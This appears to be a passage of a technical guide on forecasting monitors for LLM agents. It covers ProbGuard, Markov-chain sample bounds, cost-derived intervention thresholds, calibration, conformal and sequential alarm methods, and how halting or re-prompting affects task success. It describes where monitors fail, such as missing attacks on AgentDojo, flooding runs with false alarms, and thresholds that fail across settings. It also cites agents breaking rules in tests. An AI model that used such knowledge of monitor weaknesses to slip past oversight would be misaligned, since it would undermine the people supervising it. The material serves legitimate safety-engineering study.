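The researchers tested ProbGuard's forecasts on self-driving software in simulated traffic. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation. The longest reported warning, 38.66 seconds, came with a threshold of 0.7, which also made the monitor flag every safe scenario.

The 38.66 seconds of warning is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works. A monitor that raised the alarm whenever the engine started would give even longer warnings, but an alarm that goes off on every drive carries no information.

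The short warnings matter more. A check takes about 100 milliseconds, ten times the shortest warning, so in that scenario the violation would have happened before the monitor finished the check. Even an instant alarm would have left too little time to brake, because a car at 50 km/h travels only 14 centimetres in 0.01 seconds. Storing the probabilities in a table beforehand speeds up the check, which the researchers reported took 5 to 28 milliseconds in 2025, but the car would still need time to brake.

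Figures from the 2025 version may explain why a strict threshold flagged everything. In a left-turn scenario, the model estimated the chance of an eventual collision at 47% when the road was clear and the car was almost stationary, 42% when the road was clear and the car was moving, and 57% when the car was moving and an oncoming vehicle had right of way. The probability of staying safe was therefore between 43% and 58%, so a threshold of 0.7 raises the alarm in all three situations.

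A 47% chance of crashing on a clear road is too high to be believable for ordinary traffic. The dangerous scenarios came from a search for situations in which the software breaks traffic laws, so crashes were probably far more common in the data than on a real road. A shop could similarly overestimate the risk of complaints if it trained a model mainly on conversations that ended in them.

These tests measured prediction only. The monitor did not brake or steer, so they say nothing about how many trips it would have spoiled.

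### Halting and re-prompting a household agent

The household tests did include interventions. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini carried out tasks in simulated homes. When the probability of staying safe fell below the threshold, the monitor either halted the run or re-prompted the agent by giving the model the current abstract state, explaining why that state looked risky, and asking it to think again.

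| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed runs | Tasks lost per violation averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% | |
| Halts below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 1.29 |
| Halts below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 0.95 |
| Re-prompts below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 0.44 |

Halting runs at random before they begin would lose 59.38/40.63 = 1.46 tasks per violation averted. The strict halting monitor does only a little better. It cut unsafe runs by 94% and left 10.42% of tasks completed, while random halting would have left 3.8% completed for the same cut. Re-prompting is clearly the better use of the same forecast, although one run in seven was still unsafe with re-prompting.

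The early alarms are probably the cause. In the stove example, the model's estimate at Start was 0.8, the share of the 30 runs that ended safely. If the recorded household runs were about as risky as the unmonitored ones in the table, the average estimate at the start of a task was around 0.6. A monitor with a threshold of 0.9 would then have halted many runs at the first step, before it had any information about them.

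The 2025 version also tests AgentSpec, whose hand-written rules cut unsafe runs to 19.79% with no loss in completion. Both results are better than those from halting at 0.5. Re-prompting prevented a further 5.7 violations per 100 runs but completed 11.6 fewer tasks, or about two for each extra violation prevented. On these figures, a team that can write good rules should start with them and then ask what forecasting adds.

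It isn't clear what "completed" means in these results. The researchers define it as reaching the goal state, and note that a run can do this and also enter an unsafe state. Yet without a monitor, the shares of unsafe and completed runs add up to 100%, apart from rounding. Either every run did exactly one of the two, or the number that did both happened to equal the number that did neither.

We can't tell from the published percentages whether re-prompting by the monitor raised or lowered compliant success. If no completed run was unsafe, compliant success fell from 59.38% to 47.74%. If as many completed runs were unsafe as the figures allow, it rose from 18.75% to 33.67%.

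The size of the drop in task completion is also uncertain. The percentages are consistent with 192 runs without a monitor and 199 with re-prompting. If those runs are independent, the 95% interval for the drop is about 2 to 21 points, and it would be wider if some runs repeated the same tasks. Re-prompting at random moments was not tested and might have worked just as well.

Neither domain resembles a refund agent's work. In 2025 the researchers said they left out text-based assistants, such as agents for email and banking, because benchmark versions of those tasks have little randomness and violations are easier to predict. That may be true of the benchmarks, but a shop's customers are less predictable.

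### How many runs the model needs

The estimates in the stove example rest on 30 runs, the same number used in ProbGuard's experiments. The theory behind ProbGuard's sample-size guarantees comes from *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille, Genest and colleagues, 2020). "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the estimated probability is guaranteed to be within ε of the true one, except with a small probability δ.

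Their weaker guarantee covers a single number, the probability of failure from the start of a run. If p is the observed share of runs that fail, it requires

n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2/δ) × [¼ − (|½ − p| − ⅔ε)²]

runs. The square bracket is never larger than ¼. With an allowed error of 10 points and 95% confidence, the requirement is therefore at most 200 × 3.69 × ¼, or 185 runs. Put the other way round, 30 runs guarantee an error of no more than about 25 points. For a monitor that has to tell 0.7 from 0.9, this is not much use.

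The bound is cautious. An ordinary 95% interval for 30 runs extends at most 18 percentage points either side of the estimate. Bazille and colleagues tested their method 1,000 times on each of two small systems. The estimate was within the allowed error 999 times on one and 995 times on the other, although they had promised only 950.

A more serious limitation is that the weaker guarantee covers the probability of failure only from the start of a run, while a monitor also needs it from states in the middle, where the data are thinner. Bazille and colleagues prove that, without smoothing, the chain's probability of failure from the start always equals the share of recorded runs that failed, as it did for the stove, so it can be calculated without a Markov chain. The robot reached Heated only 15 times and stayed safe in 9 of them, which gives a 95% interval of 36% to 80% for the chance of staying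 safe from that state.

Their stronger guarantee covers every property that can be written in CTL, another temporal logic, including properties about what happens after the run reaches a particular state. It requires smoothing, a correct list of possible transitions (which ProbGuard's engineer supplies), and enough visits to every state. The required number of visits grows with the square of a factor that measures how much small errors in the transitions can distort the final answer.

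That distortion can be large. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 98% chance of staying in its current state, a 1% chance of moving to a good ending and a 1% chance of moving to a bad one. Its chance of eventually reaching the bad ending is 50%. If the model's probabilities are instead 1.5% for the good ending and 0.5% for the bad one, each is off by only half a percentage point, but the estimated chance of eventually reaching the bad ending falls to 25%.

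ProbGuard calculates that certification would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the weaker guarantee and, in the household domain, 530 to 100,000 for the stronger one. It used only 30 runs, so its theorem, though sound, does not certify the models that produced the results.

Much of the data is needed because some states are rare. Bazille and colleagues tested a machine with nine components that fail and get repaired. They needed an average of 1,386 observed transitions to estimate its probability of total failure, but 1.87 million for the stronger guarantee, because the machine has to repeatedly reach the state where all nine components are broken. An agent's most dangerous states may be just as rare.

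A model built from few runs may also miss rare transitions, just as a few sampled continuations can miss a rare violation. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Automata from Agent Traces* that it takes about 693 runs to be 95% sure of seeing all 51 of a programming agent's transitions, if each appears in at least 1% of runs.

Smoothing fills such gaps with a guess, and the size of the guess matters when data are scarce. Bazille and colleagues choose the constant so that smoothing adds at most a tenth of the allowed error. For the stove's Cooking state, that constant would be about 0.07 instead of 1. This lowers the estimated chance of moving straight to Unsafe from 2.3% to 0.2%, and thirty runs are too few to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

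The 2025 version of ProbGuard also learned a separate chain for each task or setting. A shop with 20 kinds of request would need 185 runs for each to get the weaker guarantee, or 3,700 in total, and would have to collect them again whenever the agent changed.

### When the current state is not enough

All of these calculations except the simple share of failed runs assume that the agent is a Markov chain over the chosen states, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one, however the agent got there. A language model breaks this assumption by design, since its input is the whole history. How much this affects the estimates depends on whether the predicates keep the parts of the history that matter.

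The stove data could include a failure of this kind without showing it. Suppose a robot that has interrupted its cooking once tends to get distracted again. Suppose also that 6 of the 15 times the robot reached Heated came after an interruption, and that it walked out with the stove on in all 6 but finished safely in the other 9. These counts match the table, so the model still gives every robot in that state a 60% chance of staying safe, even though the chance is zero after an interruption and 100% otherwise.

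With a threshold of 0.7, the monitor would intervene unnecessarily with the nine careful robots, while with 0.5 it would fail to intervene with the six careless ones. More runs would not help, because they would only make the 60% estimate more precise. Comparing the predicted and actual share of safe runs would not reveal the problem either, because the estimate at Start would remain correct.

Adding the predicate "has the robot interrupted its cooking?" fixes this case. But someone has to think of it, and each new predicate divides the same runs among more states. For the refund agent, likely candidates for extra predicates are a failed identity check, a customer who has already complained, and an earlier intervention by the monitor.

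*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes a statistical test for the assumption. The test fits one model that uses only the current state and another that also uses the previous one, then checks whether the second predicts the data well enough to justify its extra parameters. On 15 artificial datasets in which the previous state did matter, the test rejected the simpler model every time. Another test, which compared only how long successful runs took with what the model predicted, never rejected it, so a model can correctly predict how long successful runs take and still be wrong about what the agent will do next.

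The better of the two tests would still miss the distracted robot. The state before Heated is always Cooking, whether or not the robot was interrupted earlier, so looking one state further back does not reveal the interruption. The experiments also used only artificial data, and the paper states that they do not show that real agents are Markov chains.

Real agents follow fairly regular patterns. Cho and colleagues built models from twelve public collections of agent runs, using the agent's most recent action as the state, and the models needed only 7 to 43 states. Knowing the last action removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one; the rest was due to chance or earlier history. On some datasets, features based on these states predicted task failure well, though failing a task is not the same as breaking a rule. On the best dataset, a failing run got a higher risk score than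 a successful run 94% of the time.

States of this kind need no hand-written predicates, which makes them attractive for a shop with thousands of logged conversations. But the last action alone cannot express either of the shop's rules. After the agent looks up a second order, the state is "looked up an order", regardless of whether the identity check succeeded ten steps earlier or a refund is due. In a usable model, each state would have to include both the last action and what each rule still requires.

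Cho and colleagues also found that a single model built from the runs of four language models on τ²-bench could replay each one's runs without meeting an unknown transition. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape an agent's behaviour more than the language model does. This conclusion is convincing for the list of possible transitions, but the four language models may not make those transitions equally often, and the estimated risk depends on how often they do. A shop that replaces its language model could probably keep its states and its list of possible transitions, but would need new runs to estimate the probabilities.

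## Choosing when to intervene: thresholds, false alarms and calibration

A monitor needs a threshold before it can act on a forecast, whether the forecast comes from sampled continuations or past runs. *ProbGuard* tested several thresholds, one of which flagged every safe scenario in the driving tests. Operators can do better than trial and error by weighing the harm from violations against the harm from interventions.

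### Deriving a threshold from costs

Let p be the predicted probability that the run will break a rule if the monitor does nothing. An intervention averts a share e of the violations it responds to. A violation costs L and an intervention costs C, both measured in completed tasks. Intervening saves p × e × L on average, so it is worthwhile when

p > C / (e × L)

Suppose a reminder prevents 65% of predicted violations, and a violation is as bad as losing two completed tasks. Suppose also that one reminder in ten makes a task fail that would have succeeded, an average loss of 0.1 tasks per reminder. The shop should then send a reminder when the probability of a violation is above 0.1/(0.65 × 2) = 0.077, or about 8%, even if the agent would probably have kept the rules without it.

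If the reminder averted only 20% of violations, the threshold would be 25%. Halting the run prevents every breach of Rule 1 but gives up the task. If the agent normally completes 70% of its tasks, halting loses an average of 0.7 tasks and is worthwhile only when the risk of a breach exceeds 35%, but a reminder is still the better choice until the risk reaches about 86%.

Doctors weigh treatments in a similar way. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, a paper on medical statistics, considers a case where a missed cancer does four times as much harm as an unnecessary procedure. The patient should then have the procedure if the risk of cancer is above 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. This calculation counts the harm of a procedure only when it is unnecessary. The equivalent threshold for the refund agent is C/(C + eL), or 7.1%, which is appropriate if a run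 that breaks a rule has no task value left to lose.

The value of e can change during a run. Once the agent has accepted the coat from the customer who can't read her code, a reminder can't prevent a breach, so e is zero and reminding the agent is pointless even if the risk is 100%. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by replaying runs from the same state with different actions in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator. They trained one model to predict failure and an otherwise identical one to predict the benefit of intervening. Regret, the value lost by not making the best choice, was 0.51 with the first model and 0.09 with the second. The gains were small on two reasoning benchmarks.

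The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. When the monitor can safely wait, as with a refund that isn't due yet, it should apply the threshold at the last moment when intervening would still work.

### Rules without an acceptable exchange rate

Some shops will say that no number of completed tasks makes up for paying a fraudster. L is then infinite and the threshold is zero, so the monitor intervenes whenever the estimated risk is above zero. For a rule like this, blocking the forbidden action directly is better than trying to predict it. *RATION* (2026) describes an access-control system that blocks calls that break explicit constraints, but only prompts the agent to reconsider when it exceeds a softer limit on its activity. After each prompt, the system raises the soft limit by 50% so that it doesn't keep interrupting the agent at the same level of activity.

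Where a gate isn't enough, the shop can set a violation budget instead of a price, such as violations in at most 1% of runs. Suppose 2% of runs break a rule without a monitor. The monitor then has to prevent half of these violations. Since a reminder works 65% of the time, the monitor has to send a reminder in 77% of the runs that would otherwise break a rule, and the shop picks the highest threshold that achieves this. A budget of 0.5% would be impossible to meet, because even a reminder in every run leaves 0.7% of runs with a violation.

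A budget still implies an exchange rate between violations and lost tasks. If the shop needs a threshold of 2% to meet its budget, it is treating a violation as if it were as bad as losing 0.1/(0.65 × 0.02), or 7.7, tasks. When riskier customers arrive, meeting the same budget requires more interventions, and nobody has decided whether preventing the violations is worth the extra lost tasks.

### When violations are rare

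Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the runs that would break a rule and in 5% of those that wouldn't. If 2% of runs would break a rule, 10,000 runs produce these alarms:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Would break a rule | 200 | 180 |
| Would keep the rules | 9,800 | 490 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms (27%) are right, but with the values above that is enough to justify the reminders. They lose 67 tasks and avert 117 violations, which are together as bad as losing 234 tasks. In general, reminders are justified when the share of alarms that are right exceeds the same threshold, C/(eL), which is 7.7% here.

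If only 0.2% of runs would break a rule, just 3.5% of the monitor's alarms are right, and it does more harm than good. It breaks even when about 0.47% of runs would break a rule. This problem is easy to miss in tests where violations are common. About 40% of runs were unsafe in ProbGuard's household experiment, and at that rate 92% of this monitor's alarms would be right.

### Many checks in one run

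The 5% in that example is the share of safe runs with at least one false alarm. Monitors check every step, and the errors accumulate. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5%

If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 5% of runs would require a false alarm rate of about 0.1% per step. Successive checks usually see nearly the same history, so their errors are correlated and the actual rate per run is lower than independent errors would produce. If every check made the same mistake on the same runs, a 1% rate per step would also be a 1% rate per run.

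The shop should therefore count false alarms per run. Gao (2026) makes the same point about retries in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. If an agent may attempt a task ten times, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt means a 40% chance of at least one false alarm per task, assuming the attempts are independent.

### Calibration and ranking

The cost formula works only if the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often violations happen. Of the runs it gives a 10% risk, for example, about 10% should break a rule. A monitor can rank runs well by risk without being calibrated. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen run with a violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

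Here is an invented monitor that ranks well but exaggerates:

| Runs | Violations | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 | 0.25% | 10% |
| 1,500 | 60 | 4% | 30% |
| 500 | 120 | 24% | 70% |

The monitor's AUROC is 0.90, but all its predictions are above the 8% threshold, so the shop sends 10,000 reminders. These make 1,000 tasks fail and prevent violations as bad as 260 failed tasks. With the true risks, the shop would send reminders only in the last 500 runs, which would make 50 tasks fail and prevent violations as bad as 156 failed tasks. The AUROC would still be 0.90, because correcting the probabilities doesn't change their order.

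*Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a detector that reads a model's internal signals had an AUROC of 1.000 but a balanced accuracy of 0.500, the level of guessing, because its threshold came from a different setting. Resetting the threshold alone raised balanced accuracy to 0.972.

A calibrated monitor is not useful if it cannot tell risky runs from safe ones. A monitor that gives every run a 2% risk is perfectly calibrated if 2% of runs break a rule, but it never raises an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about near-constant predictions in general. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case, in which GPT-5.2-Codex judged patches written by the same model. On average, it gave the patches a 73% chance of success, but only 35% worked. A standard rescaling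 reduced the average gap between predicted and actual success to 0.01, but the AUROC was only 0.58.

A monitor that ranks cases well may still not raise useful alarms. Gao tested a monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, and found an AUROC of 0.92. At the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would be impractical to use. Even alarms that are usually right can reduce task success. Vasudev and colleagues report a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions cut one model's success by 26 points.

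A shop can recalibrate a monitor by comparing its predictions with what happened in recorded runs. If the threshold is 8%, calibration matters most at low probabilities, and the shop needs around 500 runs with similar scores to reliably tell a 4% risk from an 8% risk.

### Setting a threshold from held-out runs

A team that doesn't trust its monitor's probabilities can choose a threshold directly, based on its error rate on held-out runs, which are labelled runs that weren't used to build the monitor. A threshold with a 5% false alarm rate on those runs may have a higher rate on new ones. Conformal risk control adds a small correction for this.

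Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, used it to build a system known as CRC Monitor. A separate verifier model gives the output a safety score after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers count how many of n safe held-out runs would have had an alarm at any step. They pick the strictest threshold for which

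(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may flag four of them. With fewer than 19, no threshold qualifies. Because the count covers whole runs, it already includes the accumulation of errors over many steps.

The guarantee holds on average over the possible sets of held-out runs, so an unlucky set can still give the shop more than 5% false alarms. A stricter version limits the chance of exceeding 5% to a chosen δ. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), it needs at least 59 safe runs. With 99 safe runs, an exact calculation allows only one false alarm among them, instead of the four allowed by the average guarantee. Both versions assume that held-out and future runs are exchangeable, which in practice means they come from the same mix of customers, agent and rules. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant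 to give 10% false alarms gave 19% to 20% on the test cases.

The same method can instead limit missed violations, by counting unsafe runs that never trigger an alarm. A 5% limit requires at least 19 unsafe runs. If 2% of a shop's runs break a rule, the shop has to record and label about 950 runs to find that many.

### Sequential tests

A different approach is to add up evidence over the run. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, compare how likely the verifier's scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

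Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ)

where p₀ describes the scores of failing runs and p₁ those of successful runs. This ratio is an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the run is in fact successful. It resembles a gambler's money in a fair game. A theorem called Ville's inequality puts the chance that it ever reaches 1/α at no more than α, however many steps the run has. An alarm at 20 therefore flags at most 5% of successful runs.

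Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of the steps of failing runs and 20% of the steps of successful ones, independently at each step. Each step with the sign multiplies M by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each step without it multiplies M by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the sign appears at every step except the third, M starts at 1 and becomes 3, 9, 4.5, 13.5 and 40.5, and the alarm sounds at step 5. In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so M does not grow on average.

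In practice p₀ and p₁ are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio from labelled runs, which breaks the exact guarantee. They restore a weaker one by recording the highest value of M in each successful held-out run and setting the threshold near the top of those values. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of held-out runs, the false-alarm rate is then at most α. Their settings for an overall limit of 5% require at least 116 successful held-out runs. *Learn then Bet* (2026) describes a newer variant that bets on yes-or-no signals built from rules a language model proposes.

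With a false-alarm limit of 40%, e-valuator flagged 31% of successful runs and 78% of failing ones on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. Using the verifier's scores as probabilities flagged 60% of successful runs. Recalibrating the scores didn't keep false alarms within the limit either, because calibration concerns how many runs with a given score fail, while the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that ever get a low score.

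A single threshold on the verifier's score, set with the same kind of guarantee, caught only 36% of failing runs in that test. Schirmer and colleagues, however, found such a threshold about as good as e-valuator. The verifiers may explain the difference, since the single threshold on HotpotQA used only 12 points of its 40-point allowance, perhaps because many runs had the same score. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate results for Schirmer and colleagues' comparison at a 20% limit:

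| Test | Caught by CRC Monitor | Caught by e-valuator | Alarm point, CRC Monitor | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral 7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Maths, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| Harmful text, FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Harmful conversations, Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The alarm point is the average share of the output produced before the alarm, counting only the failures each system caught. CRC Monitor's earlier alarms in the last row may therefore partly reflect that it missed the failures that are hard to spot early.

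Neither system's results show that stopping runs is worth it. On maths problems, stopping the runs e-valuator flagged kept 86% of the original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens. Halting a random 16% of runs before they start would keep 84% of the accuracy and use 84% of the tokens. If 2% of the refund shop's runs break a rule, a monitor that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the rest would be right in only 7.5% of its alarms, just below the 7.7% the shop needs for stopping runs to be worthwhile.

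### Which error each method limits

Other systems use conformal risk control to limit the harm that gets past the monitor. *CORA* (2026) describes a system for agents that operate mobile phones, which aims to limit the share of executed actions that are harmful. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies the method to the fields of a tool call, such as a recipient or an amount, and sets a separate risk limit for each type of field.

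| Method | Error it limits | Strength of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Schirmer and colleagues, basic version | share of safe runs with any alarm, or share of unsafe runs with none | on average over held-out sets |
| Schirmer and colleagues, stricter version | the same | for all but a share δ of held-out sets |
| Sadhuka and colleagues, known ratio | chance that a successful run ever has an alarm | exact, for runs of any length |
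| Sadhuka and colleagues, estimated ratio | the same | for all but a share δ of held-out sets |
| *CORA* | rate of harmful actions among executed ones | on average |
| *Beyond Aggregate Risk* | share of fields that are both in violation and allowed through | on average, for each type of field |

Schirmer and colleagues say e-valuator can't limit missed failures, but Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the two hypotheses would let it do so. None of these methods limits the share of alarms that are wrong, which also depends on how common violations are. The limits on alarms apply to runs that the monitor only watches, and no longer hold once its interventions change what the agent does.

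### Early alarms and accurate alarms

An early alarm leaves more time to prevent a violation but rests on less evidence. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models rate how relevant each turn of failed conversations and agent runs was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant, and the first one came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through.

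Agents also change course, which can make failure hard to predict early. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's stated confidence and similar signals predict failure on research questions. Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, while stated confidence at the final step reached 0.85. In one benchmark, agents changed search direction in 87% of runs, so low confidence in an early direction was a poor predictor of failure. *BAGEN* (2026) reports a similar delay. In runs that eventually failed, models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of their budget.

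These studies concern failed tasks. Rule violations may be easier to foresee because a monitor can track exactly what each rule still requires. In the coat example, the unread code is also strong evidence, and it appears at step 2.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentForesight*, trained a small model to raise an alarm at the "decisive error", the earliest step at which a correct action could have turned a failing run into a success. After each step, the model receives only the run so far and either lets it continue or raises an alarm and identifies the faulty step. For training data, they inserted errors into successful runs and kept those that then failed. They also used natural failures in which several language-model judges had located the error. They trained the model first on pairs of histories, one ending just before the error and one just after, and then with rewards for identifying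 a step close to the right one.

| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Safe runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |
| Failing runs with the right step named | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Average distance from the right step, when detected | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |

If 2% of runs failed, AgentForesight would raise about two false alarms for each failure it located correctly, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would raise about 39. AgentForesight's advantage was smallest on open-ended agent tasks, which most resemble a shop's work. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

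In one run, a search agent returned the wrong town at step 3. Gemini 3 Flash placed the error at step 2, AgentForesight placed it at step 5, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never raised an alarm. Even a perfectly timed alarm comes after the faulty step and before the next one, which is soon enough to repeat a search but too late to undo the acceptance of the coat.

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict failure within different numbers of steps (the horizon), with thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms. Longer horizons consistently produced earlier alarms, but on some benchmarks the monitors caught fewer failures.

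A team can use the cost formula to choose between an early alarm and a late one. Suppose the early alarm catches 60% of violations with a 10% false alarm rate, and a reminder averts 65% of the violations it catches. The late alarm catches 90% with a 2% false alarm rate, but a reminder averts 20% of those. If 200 of 10,000 runs would break a rule and the formula's other values are as before, the early alarm gains 46 tasks and the late one gains 34. If each reminder meant a loss of 0.15 task instead of 0.1, the early alarm would lose 9 tasks and the late one would still gain 16.

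## What intervening does to the agent's task

The comparison of early and late alarms depended on whether each reminder was assumed to lose 0.1 or 0.15 of a completed task. To measure the actual loss, a tester has to find out how often an intervention ruins a run that was going well and how often it rescues one that wasn't.

### What an intervention changes

A monitor can change the agent's input, its action, the state of its surroundings or the continuation of the run. Each option needs something different and can do harm in a different way:

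| What changes | Example for the refund agent | What it needs | How it can spoil a good run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | add a reminder that a refund is due | an agent that responds sensibly to reminders | the agent assumes it made a mistake and drops a sound plan |
| Action, by resampling | draw five proposals and keep the safest | extra model calls | the safest proposal does the least work |
| Action, by replacement | issue the refund in place of a message | a second model or a fixed fallback | the new action doesn't fit the agent's plan |
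| Action, by blocking | reject a refund without an identity check | a precise rule and correct labels | a mistaken block removes a necessary step |
| State | cancel an accepted return and let the agent try again | reversible actions | the agent repeats work and runs out of steps |
| Continuation | stop, or pass the customer to an employee | a person, if someone still has to serve the customer | the agent never finishes |

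TRAC's injected reminders change the input, while its resampling and switching change the action.

Undoing an agent's action is harder in a real shop than in a simulator. The shop can restore its database, but the customer may have already read "your return is accepted." If the monitor also deletes that step from the agent's history, the agent may refuse a return that the customer thinks was accepted.

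### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose a tester runs the same N tasks with and without a monitor. Without it, the agent fails F tasks and completes S. A recovery is a task that fails without the monitor and succeeds with it, and a disruption is the reverse. Three rates describe the result:

- p = F/N, the failure rate without the monitor
- r, the share of the F failures that the monitor turns into successes
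- d, the share of the S successes that it turns into failures

The monitor gains r × F tasks and loses d × S. Dividing by N gives the change in the success rate:

change in success = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (r + d) > d, so the monitor raises success only if

p > d / (r + d)

The right-hand side is the break-even failure rate. An agent that rarely fails gives the monitor few tasks to rescue and many to ruin.

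Monitor A, the invented monitor that reminded the refund agent of the rule, lowered completions from 140 of 200 tasks to 135. If it disrupted 30 tasks and rescued 25, then d is 30/140, or 21%, and r is 25/60, or 42%. At those rates the monitor breaks even when the agent fails 34% of its tasks without it. This agent fails only 30%, so success falls by 2.5 points. If the agent failed half its tasks, the same r and d would raise success by 10 points.

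That last step assumes that r and d stay the same when the failure rate changes. For the runs that produced the three rates, the formula gives the same answer as subtracting one success rate from the other. It is a prediction only when someone applies the rates to different tasks.

### A critic, two interventions and three agents

Vasudev and colleagues, at the AI company Writer, proposed this accounting in February 2026 and tested it with a monitor they call a critic. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, each labelled with whether the run eventually succeeded. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 steps from tasks it had not seen. Those steps came from only 21 tasks, so the figure is less certain than it would be with 1,372 independent steps.

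When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action, which the researchers call rollback, or let the action stand and warned the agent to reconsider because it might lead to failure. The researchers tested both interventions with the critic's raw and calibrated probabilities, for four settings in total. In each task, the agent could take up to 15 actions and the critic could intervene up to three times.

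The experiments tested three open-weight models as agents on 100 HotpotQA questions, 30 tasks from GAIA (a test of general assistants that browse the web and use tools) and 202 household tasks in ALFWorld. The critic was not trained on data from ALFWorld. Most figures below are averages of three runs per task, and the ranges cover the four settings.

| Agent | HotpotQA, without → with | GAIA, without → with | ALFWorld, without → with |
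|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

The clearest result was for MiniMax-M2.1, whose success on HotpotQA fell from 64% to 38% with rollback and the raw probabilities. GLM-4.7's success did not fall in the same setting. The researchers estimate that the experiment could reliably detect changes of about 5 percentage points on HotpotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld, so most of the other differences are too small to interpret.

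That includes the one gain they report as statistically significant, 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld with warnings and raw probabilities (52 successes instead of 35 in 606 runs). The p-value of 0.014 comes from a one-sided test, and correcting it for the four settings would raise it to about 0.056. The researchers treat the gain as directional evidence. In 3 of the 12 combinations in their results, intervening lowered performance on ALFWorld, although they write that no intervention did. Those losses were 0.3 to 1.3 points and could easily be chance too.

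### Why MiniMax lost so much

With the critic, the share of MiniMax's HotpotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Among the runs that did produce an answer, about 66% were right without the critic and roughly 70% with it. The interventions apparently used up the agent's 15 actions without making its answers worse, so a higher limit might have prevented much of the loss in task success, though the researchers did not test this.

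In one of Qwen's runs, for example, the agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, and it immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened before the agent could submit the answer, so the agent searched the web instead. The search set off another alarm, and the agent ran out of steps without answering.

In every disruption Vasudev and colleagues traced, the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps if left alone. They recommend banning interventions that early, but the evidence for a ban is mixed. When they allowed rollback only after step 5, Qwen scored 53% on HotpotQA, compared with 51% under the ordinary critic and 57% with no critic. On ALFWorld, where the ordinary critic had helped, limiting it to late interventions left success no better than without a critic, at 4.3% with rollbacks and 5.8% with warnings.

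False alarms were also far more common than an AUROC of 0.94 might suggest. In one batch of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen answered 58 correctly on its own, but 78 of the runs with the critic had at least three interventions. At least 36 of those runs were on questions Qwen had answered correctly on its own, since it had got only 42 wrong. The first intervention caused some of the later alarms. In live runs, the critic's predictions do not seem to have been very accurate, although the paper's title, *The Intervention Paradox*, suggests that accurate predictions led to bad interventions.

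The frequency of interventions cannot explain why MiniMax did so much worse than GLM. The researchers point out that calibration cut GLM's interventions from 2.50 to 0.73 per task, but MiniMax's only from 2.78 to 2.71. Yet even with 2.50 interventions per task, GLM scored 70.3% on HotpotQA, the same as without a critic. The two agents must have reacted differently to interruptions. A team that changes its language model therefore has to retest its interventions, even if it keeps the same monitor.

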